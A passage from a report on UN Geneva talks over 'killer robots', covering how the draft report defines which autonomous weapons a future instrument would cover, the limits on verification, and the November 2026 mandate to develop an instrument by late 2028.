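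The report provisionally settles which weapons a future instrument would cover. The chair recorded the group's understanding that a system is characterised by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The loitering munition qualifies because it selects its own target from the armoured vehicles in its search area. A weapon that people send against a particular formation they have identified may not qualify. It remains unclear whether the drone swarm would qualify if the tank formation scattered before it arrived, since the swarm would then be searching for targets that people had identified only as a group.

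Outsiders gain almost no means of checking. Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The United States favoured voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons, to build confidence. In such exchanges, an army could choose to reveal how it trains its officers or reviews a software update.

### The mandate of November 2026

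The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the parties, but any one party can block a decision.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference agreed on "develop". Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

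The decision came early on 21 November. A News reported that the expert group has two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

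The two years matter more to the four terms than the change of verb does. The expert group recommended its elements without prejudice to later discussions, so delegations can propose the missing words again. Norway, Ireland, Brazil and Mexico all said in September that they regretted losing some of those words. The American delegation suggested that a future group set up smaller bodies for particular legal and technical issues. Such a body could write the definitions that Russia said it needed and take up the Utrecht proposal on logs, which requires no agreement about what "explainable" means.
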